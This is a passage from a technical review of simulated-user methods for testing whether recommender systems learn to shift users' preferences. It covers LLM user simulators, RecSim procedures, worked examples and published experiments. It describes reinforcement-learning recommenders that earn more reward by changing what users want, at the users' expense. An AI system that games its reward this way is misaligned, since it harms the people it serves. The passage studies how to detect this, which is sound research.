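*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextSim, which gives simulated users a daily schedule with places, activities, moods and budgets. A user may look for travel accessories before a trip or furniture after moving house. These changes in what the user wants are exogenous drift, and an experimenter comparing two sessions could mistake them for the effect of recommendations.

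Each ContextSim user has a persona, which includes personality scores and a short description of their tastes. The program also keeps a memory of past interactions and another of feelings such as fatigue and satisfaction. On each page, the language model marks items to watch or skip, infers how tired, curious or bored the user is, and chooses an action. It then writes a reflection on the user's decisions and "evolving tastes" into memory. Recommendations can therefore lead the model to record a change in taste, while the persona still describes the old taste. The next choice depends on how the model weighs the two.

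Bougie and colleagues asked 1,000 of these simulated users to identify films that their real counterparts had watched. With equal numbers of watched and unwatched films, they were right 82.4 per cent of the time, against 79.1 per cent for an earlier system, SimUSER. In the hardest version, with nine unwatched films for each watched one, the reported accuracy of 71.2 per cent is inconsistent with the reported precision and recall, which imply about 93 per cent. In a separate test of predicted film ratings, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.451 points, compared with 0.502 for SimUSER.

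GPT-4o judged 84.1 per cent of ContextSim's decisions, along with the reasons given, to be consistent with the persona and the situation, compared with 29.2 per cent for SimUSER. Using this measure could hinder tests for manipulation, because the judge might count a user whose tastes had changed as contradicting the original persona. Training for consistency may also make simulated users harder to influence than real people.

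### Profiles that recommendations can rewrite

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents RecLoop, a simulator that updates each user's profile over time. A language model first writes a base profile from a real person's purchases. In each cycle, the simulated user picks one of five recommended products, and the recommender retrains on all the simulated users' choices. Every five cycles, the language model reviews the user's whole history and writes an updated profile, keeping the base profile as an anchor.

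This lets recommendations influence the user's written preferences. The simulated user must choose one of the five products even if none appeals, and the choice enters the history, which shapes the next profile. The anchor limits how far the profile can move, although the prompt lets the language model decide how much weight to give the anchor. A run lasts only 15 cycles, so at most two rewritten profiles can affect choices before it ends.

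Yang and colleagues measured the recommendations but not changes in the user profiles. By the last cycle with office products, the average overlap between two users' recommendations was 0.223 under SASRec, used here as a recommender, and 0.064 under OneRec, which generates recommendations as sequences of codes. The Chaney experiment showed that a difference like this can arise without any change in users' tastes.

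In other designs, whether a change counts as induced depends on the source of the update. *Diagnostic-Guided Dynamic Profile Optimization for LLM-based User Simulators in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) compares two ways of updating a profile after each step. One uses the item the simulated user chose, so the recommender can influence the profile through the items it offers. The other uses the item the real person chose next in the log. Within the simulation, the profile then changes the same way whatever the recommender shows, so the change is exogenous.

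*RecUserSim* (2025), a simulator for conversational recommenders, adds a new preference to a simulated user's record when the user responds very well to an item outside their known tastes. It treats this as discovering an interest the user already had, but the update could equally represent a taste that the recommendation created, because either way the preference enters the record only after the recommendation.

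### PsyBer-Agent's three numbers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, combine a language model with explicit variables. Their "Psy-Engine" gives each user three numbers between 0 and 1: cognitive reserve C, emotional satisfaction E and self-congruence S, which is how well the user's consumption fits their self-image. After each item, these change as follows:

C ← C + 0.35 × (A − F)

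E ← 0.65 × E + 0.35 × E*

S ← 0.65 × S + 0.35 × S*

The engine cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. The other terms come from the item and the user's memory:

- Attraction A is the average of the item's novelty and its mismatch with the user's profile.
- Fatigue F is the average of the mental effort the item demands and its similarity to recent items.
- The emotional target E* is the average of the item's fit with the profile, that fit multiplied by novelty, and the item's popularity with other people.
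- The self-congruence target S* is the fit minus a penalty for conflict, which applies when an item resembles the user's recent choices more than their long-term ones.

Suppose a new user starts at 0.5 on all three and consumes an item with a fit of 0.8, a mismatch of 0.2, an effort of 0.4, a popularity of 0.5 and no conflict. The recommender then shows two more items that are almost identical.

| Items consumed | Cognitive reserve | Emotional satisfaction | Self-congruence |
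|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The first item is novel, so it raises all three numbers. Repetition then tires the user and reduces their enjoyment, although the items still suit their self-image.

Recommendations change this user's state, but the equations keep the user's tastes fixed. Zhang, Shen and colleagues calculate the reference points for fit and conflict from data that predates the simulation, so an item with a fit of 0.8 at the start still has a fit of 0.8 after a hundred recommendations. The emotional state also fades to 12 per cent of its starting value after five items. The user's choices might still shift, because the program that makes them can also read the memory, but no variable stores a new preference.

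One of the reference points, called the user's "ideal", is an average of what the person consumed over a long period. It can therefore differ from the meta-preferences that its name suggests, which Ashton and Franklin wanted recommenders to take into account. For example, someone who had watched gossip videos for years and wished to stop would have an "ideal" full of gossip videos.

To train the simulator, Zhang, Shen and colleagues replay real clicks through the equations, match the resulting states to those in simulated sessions, and train a small, fast policy to imitate the matched clicks. The simulator uses the full language model when the policy's confidence is low. In a test where both groups used the same interface and recommender, 500 simulated users had an average click rate of 29.6 per cent, compared with 30.0 per cent for 500 real people. Removing memory lowered the simulated rate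 to 27.8 per cent, and removing the profile as well lowered it to 25.0 per cent.

Matching averages don't show that the simulated users clicked the same things as real users. The correlation between simulated and real interest in individual items was between 0.52 and 0.55 for magazine subscriptions, but only 0.12 to 0.19 for films. In a separate replay of film choices, PsyBer-Agent was right 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25.4 per cent for the best of four other language-model simulators.

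The evidence for the three numbers is weaker. Their average squared error was 0.064, compared with 0.165 for a prompt-only simulator, but the reference values came from the same equations. Zhang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish psychological validity or predict which recommender would win a live test.

### What text adds and what it costs

RecSim represents an item as little more than a topic and a quality score, whereas a language model can respond to a film's plot, a product's reviews or the wording of a headline. This matters for simulating manipulation, because real persuasion often depends on what an item says. A language model can also evaluate a new item from its description and account for a user's mood or deadline without a separate equation for each.

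The reasons a simulated user gives for a choice are poor evidence of what caused it, even when they are plausible. Corecco and colleagues asked people to score ratings and explanations out of 5. Those produced by the model Vicuna 13B averaged 3.22. When the researchers chose a rating at random and had the same model write an explanation for it, the average was still 2.87.

Text also makes the user's true preferences harder to establish. An experimenter can read that Emily likes horror, but her behaviour depends on how the language model interprets the whole prompt. Corecco and colleagues tested profiles stating explicitly that the user liked one genre and disliked all others. Mistral 7B's ratings, on a 0-to-9 scale, agreed with these profiles 72 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. Larger models generally did better across SUBER's tests, but even perfect agreement with a profile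 wouldn't provide a rule for how tastes change.

An experimenter also can't easily freeze one part of a text-based user. Simulator designers commonly assume that an "activity" trait controls only how long someone browses, while separate preferences control what they choose. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) shows that in simulation the trait also affects preferences, which distorts satisfaction scores. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test that should freeze only preferences, so it depends on keeping the two separate.

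Long simulations take a lot of time and computation. PsyBer-Agent needed about 14 days and 52 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to run five million simulation tasks. Running many users in parallel doesn't speed up the simulation of any one user, since each decision depends on the previous one. Mladenov and colleagues expect hidden user states to change over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, which would take between 7 and 70 hours for a single user at PsyBer-Agent's 2.5 seconds per decision. Training a recommender would require many such histories.

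A run with a language model is also harder to repeat exactly than a run of a numerical simulator, which needs only the same code, settings and random seed. Yang and colleagues set their model's randomness to zero, while Wei and colleagues sampled five answers for each case and averaged the accuracy. Small changes in format can also affect results. When Corecco and colleagues changed SUBER's rating scale from 0–9 to 1–10, its overall test score fell from 0.81 to 0.50, because the model can split "10" into tokens in two ways. An experimenter who changed the prompt or the model halfway through a study could easily mistake the effect for a change in the simulated users.

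### Measuring a shift

Most validation of these simulators measures how closely the simulated users resemble real people at the start, not how recommendations change them. Some early systems, including RecAgent and Agent4Rec, tried to reproduce filter bubbles, but *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) describes those attempts as limited in depth.

An experiment in *SimUSER* (2025) comes closest to measuring lasting state directly. Its recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films. After 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations, the users rated 500 randomly selected films. Ratings rose for the kinds of film they had seen most, particularly after more than 20 pages, and tended to be lower for very different kinds. Asking about films outside the current recommendations is a good way to detect a change in preference, because a higher rating can't simply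 reflect better recommendations.

The experiment has no matching group of users who saw random films, so it can't isolate the natural preference shift. The cause of the change is also uncertain, because a language model given a memory full of horror films may infer that the user likes horror, even if exposure wouldn't have that effect on a real person. This distinction makes no practical difference for the simulated user, whose taste consists of the ratings and choices the model produces, but it matters for any conclusion about people. The researchers call for validation on other data. They also fixed the recommendations in advance, so the experiment shows that these users can be shifted, but not that a recommender trained for engagement would learn to shift them.

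## How can a standard platform be turned into a test for manipulation?

The SimUSER experiment had no matched group of users and no recommender that could learn. Researchers can add both to RecSim's interest-evolution environment, which stores interests as numbers and lets consumption change them. They have to alter the environment first, because a long-horizon recommender can get a higher reward there without changing anyone's interests.

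### A procedure for RecSim

1. Remove the other reasons to plan ahead, such as the longer sessions that good documents bring. Give every session the same number of turns and every topic the same average quality. Keep interests visible to the recommender, so that it gains nothing by spending early turns finding out what users like.
2. Make one region of interests more profitable. Start users with a preference for topic A, and pay the recommender a bonus for engagement with topic B.
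3. Save a copy of each user's interests at the start, and never update it.
4. Give a duplicate of each user random recommendations for the same number of turns, and record the duplicate's interests at every turn. Averaged over several runs, these are the user's natural preferences.
5. Train a myopic and a long-horizon policy on the same reward, changing only the discount factor. Ie and colleagues used 0 and 1 for SlateQ. A factor of 1 is safe there because every session ends.
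6. Score each item the user chooses by their interest in its topic now, at the start, and at the same turn under random recommendations. Leave out the bonus, which benefits only the operator.
7. Freeze the users' interests, leave everything else alone, and train both policies again. Testing the old policies on frozen users isn't enough, because they may simply repeat what they learned before.

The code changes are small. In RecSim's tutorial, one method creates the starting user, another updates the user's state and a third ends the session. The tutorial's reward function receives only the user's responses, so the bonus for topic B must be added to the engagement recorded in each response.

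Matching users takes more care. The tutorial draws starting users from a seeded random generator, but draws the noise in engagement and satisfaction from one shared by the whole program. If a recommender also uses the shared generator, it changes the noise as well as the recommendations. Giving each user a separate generator avoids this.

### Two topics and a bonus

Suppose a session has 20 turns, and the user consumes one recommended item on each. The user starts with an interest of 0.6 in topic A and 0.2 in topic B. Engagement equals the user's interest in the item's topic, and the operator earns double for B. Each item closes a tenth of the gap between the user's interest in its topic and the maximum of 1. After n items on a topic, the interest is therefore

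A: 1 − 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ

B: 1 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ.

A myopic policy shows A because 0.6 is greater than 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Each A item makes the user keener on A, so the policy never switches. The best long-horizon policy always shows B. Its total reward is lower than the myopic policy's for the first four items and higher from the fifth.

A random recommender shows each topic half the time, so on average each gap closes by 5 per cent per turn. Replacing 0.9 with 0.95 in the formulas gives the natural preferences.

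| Users | Policy | Reward | By current interests | By initial interests | By natural interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable | Myopic (always A) | 16.5 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| Changeable | Long-horizon (always B) | 25.9 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Frozen | Both (always A) | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The long-horizon policy earns 57 per cent more than the myopic one, although the items it shows are worth less to the user under all three sets of interests. If the user's interests are frozen, always showing B would earn only 8.0, so both policies show A and the gap disappears.

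The size of the bonus matters. If B paid more than three times as much as A, even a myopic policy would start with B. If B paid less than about 1.3 times as much, always showing B would earn less than always showing A.

The example also simplifies RecSim's update rule, under which interests rise or fall at random. At an interest of 0.2, 60% of moves are upward and 40% are downward. If the steps were the same size as in the example, the average move would be a fifth as large, so a researcher who keeps the random rule may need much longer sessions.

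### Reading the results

Other combinations of results are possible, and only some of them indicate manipulation.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The long-horizon policy earns more but scores lower by initial and natural interests, and freezing interests closes the gap in reward | The policy profits from changing what users want |
| The gap in reward survives freezing | The policy gains in some other way, such as longer sessions or less boredom |
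| Freezing closes the gap, but the score by initial interests doesn't fall | The policy strengthens tastes that users already had |
| The score falls by initial interests but not by natural ones | Random recommendations would have moved users in a similar direction |
| Interests shift equally under both policies, with no gap in reward | Recommendations change users, but planning ahead adds nothing |
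| The two policies behave alike and interests barely move | There is no incentive, or the learner missed it |

If freezing closes only part of the gap, the policy probably gains in more than one way. Carroll and colleagues found the pattern in the first row, higher reward with lower scores, in an environment they built themselves.

### A published test on RecSim's users

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* borrowed ideas from RecSim and RecoGym but used a new simulator. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the procedure above by adapting the interest-evolution environment. Their version has ten topics, and the recommender shows one document at a time for up to 20 rounds. Before the first recommendation, each simulated user rates every document separately, which identifies the user's initial favourites.

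The researchers wrote two recommenders by hand. The "unbiased" one always follows the user's initial interests. The "planner" estimates how many clicks it would get in total by staying with each topic, and uses those estimates to pick documents. They then trained two neural networks to predict clicks, using equal amounts of data from the two hand-written recommenders. Only one of the networks, a GRU, remembers what the user has clicked during the session.

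| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.002 |
| Network without memory | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.007 |
| GRU | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.014 |
| Planner | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.020 |

Preference shift compares the ranking of a user's favourite documents before and after the session. It is 0 if the two rankings are the same and 1 if they have no documents in common.

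The planner got more clicks, and fewer of them went to users' initial favourites. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it gets more clicks by actively changing users' preferences, but this explanation is doubtful. A shift of 0.020 means that users' favourites hardly changed, even though 72 per cent of their clicks went to other documents. The measure could miss some change, since an interest can grow a lot without overtaking another, but it provides little evidence that users had come to prefer what they were clicking.

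Longer sessions could explain the planner's extra clicks. Session length still depended on document quality, and the researchers counted users who had left as not clicking. The planner had a lower click rate than the unbiased recommender for the first nine rounds and a higher rate from the tenth round on, as its users stayed longer. Running both recommenders on users with fixed interests would show how much of the gain depended on changing those interests.

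The GRU was trained to predict clicks, with no planning, yet it behaved much like the planner that had supplied half of its data. A myopic control in a manipulation test should therefore learn from its own interactions or from random recommendations.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison in RL4RS, where each click becomes part of the history that determines a simulated user's later responses. A reinforcement learning recommender raised the click rate from 43.8 to 55.2 per cent, while the share of clicks on initial favourites fell from almost 100 to 56.8 per cent. Preference shift was 0.77, compared with 0.65 under the recommender that followed initial preferences. There was no random recommender for comparison, so it is unclear how much of either shift was natural.

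They take this as evidence that real users can be manipulated. But the users were simulated by a neural network trained on real logs, so their responses alone don't show that tastes changed.

### When the learner finds nothing

If a trained long-horizon policy always shows A, the experimenter should also run "always B" as a fixed rule. In the two-topic example, this rule earns 25.9 against the trained policy's 16.5, so the incentive exists but training failed to find it. With more topics, the experimenter can test one fixed rule for each. If none beats the myopic policy, there may be no incentive, but a more complicated sequence could still beat it, such as one that leads users to a new topic through related items.

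A test can miss the incentive if the learner discounts the future too heavily. In the example, always showing B is the better choice only when the discount factor is above about 0.67. A learner with a factor of 0.5 would maximise its discounted reward by showing A, so it would look harmless however long it trained.

Too little exploration can have the same effect. Suppose a learner shows A 95 per cent of the time and B the rest of the time. By calculation, only about 3 per cent of its sessions reach a point where the next B item would earn more reward than the next A item. The learner has to learn from those few sessions that earlier B items made B the more rewarding choice. Repeating each exploratory action for several turns, as in the Choc-Kale experiments, would produce more such sessions.

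Pantea's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), illustrates how hard a null result is to interpret. It compared SlateQ with full-slate Q-learning on RecSim users whose interests stayed fixed, changed slightly or changed often.

| Recommender | Reward, fixed interests | Reward, mild change | Reward, frequent change |
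|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 424.2 | 421.3 | 420.1 |
| Full-slate Q-learning | 424.6 | 424.7 | 424.4 |
| SlateQ | 463.2 | 465.3 | 479.8 |

Pantea reports that SlateQ beat full-slate Q-learning by 10.57 per cent under changing preferences. But that figure matches the average across all three settings, including the one with fixed interests. The average for the two settings where interests changed is 11.3 per cent.

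Both learners nevertheless behaved myopically, recommending items close to users' current interests and not guiding them towards better documents. Average document quality stayed near 0.67. Pantea attributes this partly to the discount factor of 0.5, the only value tested, which gives a reward five steps away 3 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Training was also short, at 12,000 steps compared with 300,000 in the original SlateQ study.

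The environment may be an equally important cause. Quality doesn't depend on topic, so the recommender has no high-quality topic to lead users towards. It also has little control over users' interests, because in the update rule as printed, the consumed document affects how far an interest moves but not whether it rises or falls. Better documents extend sessions only slightly. By calculation, raising average quality from 0.66 to a perfect 1 would let users spend only about 4 per cent more time on documents. A learner with a longer horizon might therefore have behaved in much the same way.

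One result suggests that SlateQ benefited from changing interests. Its reward was 3.6 per cent higher with frequent change than with fixed interests, while the random recommender's was 1 per cent lower. SlateQ may have strengthened users' existing interests by repeatedly recommending content that matched them. Pantea measured engagement, quality and satisfaction, but testing this explanation would require a score based on users' initial interests.

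### Adding the test to KuaiSim

KuaiSim has no stored list of interests to copy or freeze, so an experimenter could keep a copy of the user with the original history and test how that copy responds to each chosen item on its own. A second copy, with a history of random recommendations, would provide the natural baseline.

The response module could read the original history at every step to freeze preferences, while the rest of the simulator ran as usual. If the gap in reward then closed, the recommender must have been exploiting the effect of history on responses, which may or may not reflect a change in taste.

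For a clearer test, the experimenter needs to build in the change in taste. They could add an explicit list of each user's interests that moves towards clicked items at a chosen rate and raises or lowers the network's predictions. A bonus for recommending one kind of video would create an incentive to shift users' interests towards it, and setting the rate to zero would remove that incentive.

Session lengths and return times should stay fixed at first, since a recommender can also increase its reward by keeping users longer or bringing them back sooner. Once return times vary, matched users will have seen different numbers of items by any given day. The experimenter must then choose whether to compare them on the same day or after the same number of items.

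### Adding the test to T-RECS

T-RECS already has stored preferences and a drift setting, but it lacks a reward that a recommender could increase by planning, because every recommender normally gets the same number of clicks. To add one, the experimenter could let users skip items, or base the reward on how well each item matches the user's preferences, with a bonus for one region.

The toolkit would also need a recommender that learns from total reward over many steps. Thantu's *DREAM Report* uses T-RECS to compare a myopic recommender with several that explore more, measuring accuracy, recommendation quality, homogeneity and fairness. Exploration can reveal tastes that a recommender would otherwise miss, but it can't replace learning from total reward, because it doesn't make the recommender account for the later effects of its choices.

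Because T-RECS users share one recommender, the random baseline requires a second run of the whole population, with the same starting users and items. The myopic and long-horizon policies should also follow the same retraining schedule, since retraining alone affects users' choices.
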